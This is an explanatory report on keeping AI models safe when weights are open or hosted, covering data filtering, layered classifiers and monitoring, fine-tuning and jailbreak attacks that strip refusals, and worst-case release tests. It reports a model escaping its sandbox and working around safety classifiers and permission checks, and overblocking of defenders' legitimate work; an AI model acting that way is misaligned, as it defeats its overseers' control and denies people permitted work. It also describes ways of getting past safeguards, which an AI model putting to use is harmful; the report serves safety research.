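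How serious this is depends on the kind of knowledge. Nobody can deduce from general principles which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, because that is a fact about what happened in the laboratory. A model can more easily deduce a general technique, or a plan that follows from textbook knowledge. Filtering should therefore stay effective longest for experimental results that appear in few places.

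### Where filtering could make release safer

Filtering suits biology best because much of the knowledge that worries biosecurity experts is specialised, and a developer can remove it while leaving most of medicine and nearly everything else. Filtering would most hinder people with little training, who can't judge which papers to collect or whether the retrained model's answers are right. An expert team could restore the knowledge, but such a team also gains less from having a chatbot. Experts could still post the retrained model, though restoring the knowledge is harder than removing refusals. Vaccine researchers and others with good reasons to ask about dangerous viruses would have to use a closed model or supply the literature themselves.

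Chemistry may be similar, but there is less evidence. Neither *Deep Ignorance* nor the medical experiments tested chemistry, and Chen and colleagues reported a single combined figure for all four kinds of weapon.

Computer security is much less suited to this approach. Attacking software and repairing it both require reading code closely, understanding how programs use memory and noticing programmers' mistakes. A developer could delete every manual on writing attacks from the training data and still train a model with most of the necessary skill, because that skill comes from ordinary programming. Removing the programming material too would ruin the product. A model can also learn by trial and error, since it can run an attack, see it fail and try again within seconds, whereas a biological experiment needs a laboratory and may take weeks.

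A low score on the WMDP security questions would be poor evidence of safety, because they test knowledge, and a model that fails them could still find flaws in a program by working through its code. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien treats it as an open question how far developers can filter out offensive security knowledge without harming a model's ordinary software engineering ability. GRAM's categories include cyberattack techniques, but deleting a model's knowledge of existing techniques wouldn't necessarily stop it from finding new ones.

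Thinking Machines, an AI company that releases open-weight models, makes a similar distinction. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), it expresses interest in reducing dangerous capabilities "that depend on specialized knowledge", through the choice of training data or through later training. In July 2026 the company considered this an open research question. The following month, in *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), it offered outside researchers up to $50,000 each in computing credits and listed some of the unsolved problems. Developers can't easily predict how a single document will affect a model, and labelling documents well requires experts, who are in short supply.

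For cybersecurity, Thinking Machines suggests a different experiment. Detecting intrusions and hardening systems may help defenders more, while exploiting flaws and evading detection may help attackers more. Researchers could train a model on the defensive skills and measure how much each side gains. The company warns that defenders might appear to have an advantage only because the model's offensive abilities are suppressed, in which case an attacker could restore them, as has already happened with unlearning.

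Filtering does nothing against harms that need no special knowledge, such as scam messages or encouragement for someone planning an attack. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for toxic text. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering can suppress precise facts found in few documents but not general tendencies, which a model can pick up from almost any text.

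The value of filtering to a developer deciding whether to release a model depends on what makes that model dangerous. If its only worrying ability is in virology, filtering might remove the main objection to release. But GLM-5.3 could presumably still have produced its 50 working attacks on Chrome even if Z.ai had removed every virology paper from its training data.

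## What safeguards does a lab keep by running the model itself, and how well do they work?

Account rules, filters, monitoring and later corrections depend on the lab running the model itself, and the protection they give varies widely between companies. In July 2026, testers found no general way past the safeguards on two leading closed models, but broke those on two others for less than $300 each.

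### One request through a hosted service

Suppose someone asks a hosted model to write a program that takes over computers through a flaw in a web browser.

The request arrives through an account, so the company can first check where the connection comes from, who is paying, and whether the account is linked to one it has banned. Anthropic, for example, does not serve some countries and looks for users there who disguise their location.

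The lab next checks the request itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, describes a two-stage check for cyberattacks. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on whatever looks related to computer security. A separate language model, called a classifier, then examines those conversations, and the service uses both results to decide whether to block them. Because the probe screens traffic first, Anthropic doesn't have to run the classifier on every message.

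If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it because of its refusal training. The model also reads a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the company places before the user's text. In Anthropic's tests with the probe and classifier off, Fable 5.1 avoided helping with 94.67 per cent of harmful requests when it had no system prompt and 99.53 per cent when it had the one for Anthropic's website. The system prompt therefore prevented about nine tenths of the failures. Each test was a single request, with no retry after a refusal. Anthropic also grades strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

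An output classifier checks the model's answer, because a harmless-looking question can lead to a dangerous answer. When Fable 5.1's safeguards flag a conversation, most versions of the service switch it to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the previous version, Fable 5, did the same with certain requests about biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities.

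The company also keeps records, so investigators can connect conversations that each looked innocent and ban the accounts behind them. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries, so they are a poor guide to how many people wanted help with something dangerous.

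Most of these layers disappear when a developer releases the weights:

| Layer | After release |
|---|---|
| Account checks | Gone, since anyone can download the file |
| Probes and classifiers | Gone, unless the developer publishes them and the user chooses to run them |
| System prompt | Gone, since users write their own |
| Refusal training | Still in the weights until someone removes it |
| Logs, later review and bans | Gone, since the developer sees none of the use |
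| Patches, feature limits and withdrawal | No effect on copies that people already have |

The table describes downloaded copies. The developer of an open-weight model can still put all of these layers around its own hosted version. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* makes this point about Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

### When the layers fail together

Companies use several layers of safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. This helps less when the layers miss the same requests.

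Suppose an input classifier, the model's refusal training and an output classifier each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests. (This is an invented figure, as are the others in this example.) If their failures are independent, the share of harmful requests that gets past all three is

**0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001**

or one in 1,000.

Now suppose that one harmful request in ten uses a disguise that works on all three layers. Each layer misses 91 per cent of the disguised requests and 1 per cent of the plain ones. Its overall miss rate is still 10 per cent, because 0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.1. But the share of requests that gets past all three layers is now

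**0.1 × 0.91³ + 0.9 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.075**

or 75 in 1,000. A company that tested each layer separately would measure the same three miss rates in both cases, and could underestimate the danger by a factor of 75. An attacker who knew about the disguise would also use it every time, and would succeed on about 75 per cent of attempts.

In practice, layers of safeguards probably fail together to some extent. Wording that hides a request's purpose from the model may also hide it from a classifier, especially if the company trained both on similar examples. One layer is more likely to catch what another misses if they use different evidence, such as the text of the request, the model's internal activity and the account's history.

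Account history also limits how many times an attacker can try. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, gets the attacker banned with probability b, and otherwise leaves them free to try again. The chance of succeeding before being banned is

**p / (p + b)**

If p = 0.001 and b = 0.05, an attacker has about a 2 per cent chance of success with each account. When someone runs a downloaded model, b is zero, so a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. But a hosted service loses much of its advantage if banned users can easily come back. An attacker who uses 50 accounts has about a 63 per cent chance overall.

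### Different safeguards for different users

A company that runs its own model can also apply looser safeguards to some customers than to others. For example, Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, but Anthropic sells Fable to the general public with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and relaxes some of these for vetted users of Mythos.

The difference in what users can do is large. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on the Chrome test, while Mythos 5.1 succeeded 222 times with its safeguards off. Every cyber test that Anthropic tried triggered Fable 5.1's classifiers, so its users got roughly the capabilities of Opus 4.8.

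eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at its release. Anthropic has one programme for verifying life scientists, and planned to add Mythos to a similar one for security specialists. It also sells a product called Claude Security, which uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for flaws and suggest repairs for a person to review. Business customers therefore benefit from the stronger model's abilities without being able to give it arbitrary instructions. OpenAI draws a similar line with GPT-6 Astra, whose public version refuses advanced cyber requests that selected users may make.

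The company can change what it blocks without releasing a different set of weights. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for flaws in source code, which programmers write and maintain, but not in compiled programs, which attackers usually have to work from when they lack the source code. Anthropic also adjusted the classifiers to block less defensive work than they did in Fable 5, but admits that they still block some harmless requests. Overblocking can harm defenders. CBS News reports that refusals by closed models hindered Hugging Face's investigation of an attack on its servers.

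None of this would survive a release, because anyone with Fable's weights would also have Mythos's.

Vetted access depends on the company knowing who its users are. The model can't easily check this itself, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. Checks on accounts can fail too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key to an account with relaxed safeguards would be much more useful to attackers.

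### What monitoring has caught

In November 2025 Anthropic described an espionage campaign, probably by a state-sponsored group, that used Claude to carry out attacks autonomously. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on cases from December 2025 to August 2026 and found that this method had spread to every type of attacker it investigated. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had AI agents monitor whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it was no longer detected.

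The report also describes five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and such research can also help develop vaccines and medicines. The cases show which layers of safeguards worked.

In the first case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Investigators followed up and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists in countries Anthropic doesn't serve access to AI models. The platform hid its users' locations and sent requests through a service that kept no records of their content. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and changed the platform to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change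 because the operator had presented it as a fix for excessive refusals.

The second case involved experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Anthropic's stronger safeguards limited the researcher to two of its weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. Withdrawing old models can also close gaps, but only if the remaining ones are better protected. The researcher had moved to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.

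Classifiers did little in the other three cases. A customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to write an entire grant application on how viruses related to smallpox evade the immune system. It took about an hour, and the classifiers allowed it because the research was meant to weaken the virus. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins largely without interruption. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, and this work fell outside that purpose.

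Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. It has a commercial interest in rules that favour companies able to run such programmes, but the cases support its conclusion. Even when a classifier identifies the subject, it often can't determine what an expert intends to do with the answer.

Monitoring also tends to catch misuse late. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, hiding its purpose and dividing the work among many sessions. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. Before Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. Anthropic could cut off further help but could not take back what Claude had already provided, just as a developer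 cannot recall released weights.

Even so, Anthropic learned what these people were doing, stopped helping them, and in several cases warned other companies or governments. After the weapons cases, it added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. CBS News notes that the biological findings were possible partly because Claude runs on a closed system.

Because nobody monitors models that people run on their own hardware, published cases are a biased record of misuse. If users did equal harm with a closed and an open model, the closed model would have far more documented cases, because the open model's misuse would have to be discovered without such monitoring. For example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese researcher built targeting software for electronic warfare using Claude alongside a model hosted on an internal network. Anthropic could describe Claude's contribution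 in detail but not the other model's.

### Fine-tuning as a service

Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models without handing over the weights. The customer uploads training examples, and the company trains a private version and runs it on its own or a partner's servers. The researchers who removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in 2023 used such a service. OpenAI and others later began screening the uploaded examples.

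FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested whether this had solved the problem. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025) reported results for the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Before fine-tuning, the models refused nearly every harmful request, and none scored above 0.06 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards, all of them scored above 0.80.

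That July, a fuller study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), extended the result to newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. OpenAI and Amazon, which offered fine-tuning for Claude, both screened customers' training data, but the researchers got past both screens. Google's service had no such screening. Fine-tuning a closed model cost about $50 on average and took one and a half to four hours. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge did about as well as before fine-tuning, so those attacks had removed the safeguards without ruining the model.

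Murphy and colleagues conclude that anyone who offers a model for fine-tuning should assume they are also releasing its "evil twin", an equally capable model with no safeguards. That assumption is sensible for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to offer, but it understates the control the company keeps, because the altered model stays on the company's or its partner's servers. In their earlier report, Murphy and colleagues note that a simple filter on the model's answers would have stopped their attack. A company that runs the model can add such a filter the next day or delete the altered version. Murphy and colleagues warn, however, that nobody knows how to guarantee safety against more sophisticated attacks of this kind.

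OpenAI has since begun to withdraw its fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and in July it closed the service to existing customers who had not recently used a fine-tuned model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the remaining customers can train new versions until 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. The decision may have been commercial and unrelated to FAR.AI's results, but it will still close this route to OpenAI's models. Google still offered fine-tuning, as did Anthropic through Amazon, when Tessl (2026), a software company, wrote about the change.

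### Getting past the safeguards with words alone

Most users of a closed model can't fine-tune it, so an attacker has to find a jailbreak, which is a wording or sequence of requests that gets past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a subject, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each question.

FAR.AI compared how well four closed models resisted jailbreaks in July 2026. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts, used a program to combine the parts into a huge number of attacks, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and estimated what it would cost an attacker using their program to find one. The results below come from FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

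| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all the subjects tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |

The researchers found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for the two weaker models. Some consisted of parts that anyone could find on public websites in about fifteen minutes. The costs are for a low-effort attacker, and experienced people found about ten times as many jailbreaks for some models. The $14,000 figure applies only to this search method, so someone with a new idea might succeed for less.

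These results show that a company doesn't get strong safeguards just by keeping its weights closed. It also has to invest in the outer layers. Finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5, a closed model, cost far less than the $4,400 Anthropic spent removing the refusals of GLM-5.3, an open one. The two sums measure different things, since the first is the cost of searching for an attack and the second is mostly the cost of computing time. FAR.AI reports that other developers already use defences against every kind of attack that worked, so companies with weaker safeguards could copy those defences.

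Other tests also suggest that the best safeguards have improved. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reports in a talk that his team has broken every leading model it tested. But in *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies also says that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Bypassing safeguards took about 5 hours for biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A model's capability had little to do with how well it resisted attack, which fits FAR.AI's view that the strength of safeguards depends on investment.

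Anthropic hired outside testers to try to break Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. One company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce attacks on known software flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, the testers got a working attack by having Fable do parts of the job that each looked harmless and using a weaker model for the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable's help.

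That explanation may be right for well-known flaws, which the testers worked on. But the approach exposes a limit of any classifier that judges one conversation at a time, and an attacker can choose an open-weight model without refusals as the second model. Later review is more likely than such a classifier to connect the pieces, if they all came from the same account and the company kept the records.

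A jailbreak of a closed model is also less permanent than a change to downloaded weights. Once the company learns of a jailbreak, it can train its classifiers on the attack, which may then stop working for everyone. Someone who has removed the refusals from a downloaded model never needs to do so again. Being able to fix jailbreaks is probably the most important advantage of hosting, although it depends on the company finding each one before somebody does serious damage with it.

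### More features to protect

The simplest hosted service takes in text and returns text. Each feature the company adds gives it something else to protect.

Fine-tuning lets customers change the model's behaviour. Tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, let the model take actions instead of only describing them. An agent, a model that carries out a long task by taking many actions, can do harm by combining steps that are each ordinary. Anthropic weighted the training data for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers towards long tasks of this kind because they make widespread abuse possible.

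A company running agents also has to guard against harmful actions that nobody asked for. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of the completions Anthropic monitored internally, the model worked around obstacles such as a safety classifier or a broken permission check to finish a user's task.

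Even minor conveniences for customers can weaken these safeguards. Anthropic hides Claude's detailed reasoning from users so that competitors can't train their own models on it. To let customers continue a task later, the service gives them a coded reference to the hidden reasoning. Anthropic says the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek found a way to turn these references back into the reasoning, and it is now developing defences against this. An option for customers who don't want the company to store their data also weakens safeguards, because it leaves investigators with nothing to review. In the chikungunya case, the platform used such an option to hide what its users were asking.

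A company can respond by switching a feature off, restricting it to vetted customers or building protection for it. Each option costs the company money or loses it customers, and it has to choose again whenever it adds a new feature.

### If someone steals the weights

All the outer layers depend on the company keeping the model's weights secret. A thief who copied the weights would be in the same position as someone who downloads an open-weight model. Selective access would offer no protection either, because someone who stole Fable 5.1 would have Mythos 5.1, including its ability to write working attacks on browsers.

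Someone who steals a model's weights might not need to remove its refusals if they take a version without safeguards. Anthropic's system card mentions one such "helpful-only" version, which exists during training. Researchers need these versions to measure a model's most dangerous capabilities, but a company has to guard them at least as carefully as the model it sells. Companies that let partners host their models also have to protect the weights in more places.

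A state or criminal group that stole a model would probably keep it secret, so the general public wouldn't get it as they would after a release. Running a very large model also requires expensive hardware. But the thief might be the sort of attacker the lab most wanted to exclude. If the theft went unnoticed, defenders would also have no warning, whereas after a public release they at least know what attackers may have. A lab that keeps weights closed because releasing them would be dangerous therefore needs security good enough to keep out the attackers it is worried about.

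Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, they collect large numbers of the model's answers and train their own model to imitate them. This is normal when the owner agrees, but Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of doing it secretly through fake accounts. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to another.

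Anthropic is accusing its competitors and has a commercial interest in stopping the practice, but its safety concern is reasonable. According to Anthropic, a model trained on Claude's answers can gain dangerous abilities in biology or cybersecurity without Claude's safeguards, even if few of those answers deal with these subjects. If a competitor then publishes the new model's weights, anyone who downloads them gets some of Claude's abilities.

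## How do developers decide on release when they assume safeguards will be removed?

In 2025 OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on questions about each stage of making a biological weapon. The version it planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer. OpenAI then fine-tuned the model to remove the refusals and make it better at biology. The fine-tuned version scored above the expert baseline of about 20 per cent, so the zero, though accurate for the release version, did not show what an attacker could make the model do.

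*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) says the key flaw in how developers had assessed open-weight models was that they measured how often the released version refuses. It proposes a worst-case test instead, in which the developer fine-tunes the model before release to be as dangerous as possible and judges it by the result. This approach doesn't depend on the safeguards surviving, because the model has to be safe enough to release without them.

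### Two rules

Let D be a score on a test of some dangerous capability, such as planning a biological attack. As before, θ stands for the released weights, a(θ) for the weights after an attack a, and B for the attacker's budget. The worst case is the highest score that any affordable attack can produce:

**W(θ) = max D(a(θ)), over all attacks a with cost(a) ≤ B**

Under an absolute rule, the developer may release the model only if the worst case stays below a danger threshold T:

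**W(θ) < T**

Under a marginal rule, the developer compares the model with what people can already download. If W_open is the worst case for the best existing open model, and m is the largest increase the developer will accept, the condition is

**W(θ) ≤ W_open + m**

In a made-up example, T is 70, the best open model scores 60 and m is 3. A new model that scores 62 passes both rules, but one that scores 66 passes only the absolute rule. If another developer has already released a model that scores 75, a new model at 74 passes only the marginal rule. Developers who use the absolute rule care about how much harm people could do with the model, while those who use the marginal rule care about how much more harm its release would make possible.

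### The gpt-oss delay

OpenAI planned to release its open-weight model in June 2025, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release that month because of an unexpected research result, according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025). He postponed it again on 11 July, a week before the new date, because OpenAI needed to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He did not know how long that would take. Altman explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, similarly wrote that "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).

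OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that the company's tests had to answer. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. High is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches it if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. The second question was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models, though OpenAI set no numerical threshold for "significantly".

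The framework also covers AI self-improvement, but Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the model for it because they considered the model far from the High threshold and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change this.

### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

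That budget is generous. OpenAI used 2.1 million GPU-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4.2 million at $2 an hour. The simulated attacker could therefore spend roughly as much on altering the model as OpenAI spent on computing to train it. Anthropic's removal of the refusals from GLM-5.3 cost about a thousandth of that. The simulated attacker mainly lacks the expertise to build a model, and the test gave it OpenAI's own training software, which few real attackers could match.

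The researchers first removed the model's refusals through reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which the model tries many answers and is rewarded for some of them, in this case those that complied with harmful requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did as well as before on a test of graduate-level science.

For biology, OpenAI then trained gpt-oss to search the web while it reasoned, since browsing had helped earlier models on biological tests. It also trained the model on public and internal biology and chemistry data sets. In early experiments, the model fell furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written instructions for experiments, so OpenAI had another of its models, o3, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

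### What the biology tests showed

The table compares the fine-tuned model with human experts on four tests.

| Test | Task | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Explain the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that usually require hands-on experience | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for a high-scoring individual | Between the two |
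| ProtocolQA | Find errors in published protocols | 54%; the median expert scored 42% | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find errors in protocols that are not online | 36.4% for a high-scoring individual | Below |

The model was better at writing about biological threats than at troubleshooting a failed experiment. That difference matters because a novice with good instructions still has to make them work in a laboratory. But these are written tests, and most contain nothing openly malicious, so they measure likely obstacles to an attack, not whether a novice using the model would overcome them.

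Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The fine-tuned model scored one point above o3 on Tacit Knowledge and below it on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the two models scored about the same on average.

The argument based on o3 is that a model no more capable than o3 must also fall below the threshold. This holds only if OpenAI was right to classify o3 as below it, which was a close call. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, points out that o3 had beaten expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. One outside reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because, it said, no other test gave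 the same information. The new TroubleshootingBench then provided some support for the classification, since o3 scored below the experts there as well.

### Hardly any gain in cybersecurity

For the cyber version, Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into software to retrieve hidden text. They tested it on professional-level challenges kept out of training. The model's score rose by less than the margin of error and ended three percentage points below o3's. They also tried five simulated computer networks, in which an attacker must chain several steps together. No model completed any of them without help.

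Fine-tuning helped less here than in biology because the original model never refused these exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. The model seldom used the web browser, which produced useful information only 4 per cent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as wasting time on slow programs, misusing tools, and giving up on promising approaches too early.

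The researchers tried several other methods, including training on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and none added more than four percentage points. Repeated attempts could help an attacker more, because the researchers estimated that the model would solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges if it had 367 tries at each. Someone searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but attacking a live system this way would risk detection.

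### The comparison with other open models

It was harder to determine how much gpt-oss would add to the capabilities of existing open models. SecureBio compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1-0528, which it treated as the best open model available, and found gpt-oss about 3 to 5 points ahead. Partway through the process, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to its own comparisons, found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art.

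SecureBio, an outside assessor, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss had a lead, but the lead disappeared in OpenAI's later comparison, mainly because other companies had released better models in the meantime. SecureBio's tests did not include Qwen 3 or Kimi K2. On OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, slightly ahead of R1 on ProtocolQA, and indistinguishable from all three rivals on the questions about biological threats. It was clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench, as was the version without malicious fine-tuning. The protocols in that test had never been online, so no model could have memorised them, and gpt-oss's lead there therefore deserves more attention than a lead on published material.

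OpenAI used jailbreaks to get round the rival models' refusals but did not maliciously fine-tune those models. It therefore compared the worst case for gpt-oss with something short of the worst case for the others, so the comparison errs on the side of caution by overstating the added risk.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High in either area. The company released the weights on 5 August 2025. Wallace and colleagues are a little more cautious than the model card, saying that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability.

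When OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for sorting content according to a written policy, it did not repeat the study. OpenAI reasoned that the earlier worst case still applied because it had made these models by fine-tuning gpt-oss without new biological or cyber data. This follows from the definition of W if the extra training is small, because an attacker could have done the same training on gpt-oss.

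### What the reviewers could and could not check

OpenAI gave three outside reviewers (METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang) an early draft of the study, unpublished details of the training data, and an hour to question the researchers. The results in that draft came from a maliciously fine-tuned version of another OpenAI model, o4-mini. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked urgent.

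Some of the changes were substantial. At METR's request, OpenAI provided fine-tuning data that more closely resembled ProtocolQA, and separate figures for failures caused by refusal and by lack of ability. It also fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overstated the models' scores, and reran every model.

METR had no say over the release and did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review and approve its public account. METR says it removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

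METR's main remaining complaint was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore see many of the scores that went into W(θ), but not the threshold T that OpenAI compared them with.

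*Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, criticises OpenAI's release decision as based on a moving target, tied to internal frameworks and made without external oversight. The case supports the first two criticisms. The third needs qualifying, because outsiders improved the tests, although none could have stopped the release. The paper adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations. By comparison, OpenAI was unusually open about its decision.

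### Inkling and staged release

A year later, Thinking Machines used a similar approach for Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither model was among the most capable in the world, so the company mainly asked whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

The company's own staff tested the models for dangerous knowledge and the ability to apply it, for ordinary misuse, and for their responses to harmful requests in 17 languages that used text, images and sound. Four outside organisations also tested the models before release: FAR.AI for help with weapons and cyberattacks, Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for their treatment of vulnerable users, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to bring out their worst-case capabilities. It concluded from these tests that release was unlikely to add material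 risk.

Thinking Machines improves on the simple marginal rule by holding that matching existing open models on dangerous capabilities is not enough to justify release, because a new model might make the same capability easier to use. It therefore also considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, its ease of customisation or its accessibility could help an attacker. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison, which relied on test scores, leaves out such differences. These differences could matter for gpt-oss, since gpt-oss-120b runs on a single large GPU and gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. Someone who could not run Kimi K2, a far larger model, might be able to run one of them at home.

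For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes staged release. A company might start with access through a monitored service, then offer fine-tuning on its own servers, or give vetted defenders access before everyone else. At each stage, it chooses the most open option that the evidence supports. A model that is too dangerous to release today might become safe enough once defenders have fixed the weaknesses it can exploit.

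Unlike a single test, a staged release lets the company learn from actual use while it can still withdraw the model. It also gives defenders time to prepare. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai did something similar with GLM-5.3, carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems before it opened the weights. But the last stage is as irreversible as any other release of weights, and the company learns little from months of monitored use about what people would do with the model once they could change its weights and nobody was watching.

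### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's policy used to be to publish all of its model weights, according to its earlier account of how its models work. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* reported in September 2025, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the company had evaluated its models' dangers internally. The article noted that Chinese companies do not announce such findings.

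In December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of a new policy on systemic risks, meaning severe and widespread harms from the most capable models. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, sets out its three levels:

| Level | Capability of the new model | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model on comparable benchmarks | Release allowed |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the world frontier | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, explicit approval and tests without guardrails; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
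| L3 | At or above the world frontier | No release unless DeepSeek can show, and records internally, a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and its red lines |

A red line is a limit that the developer treats as unacceptable to cross, so it plays the part of T. The policy combines the two rules. L1 is a marginal rule with m set slightly below zero, since the new model has to be weaker than the best open one. L3 is an absolute rule with a safety margin s:

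**W(θ) + s ≤ T**

The policy is a large change for a company that used to release everything. At L2, it requires testing the model without its guardrails, as the gpt-oss study recommends. OpenAI went further than removing guardrails, though. Removing them shows what the model can already do, but a developer would have to train the model further to find out what capabilities an attacker could add.

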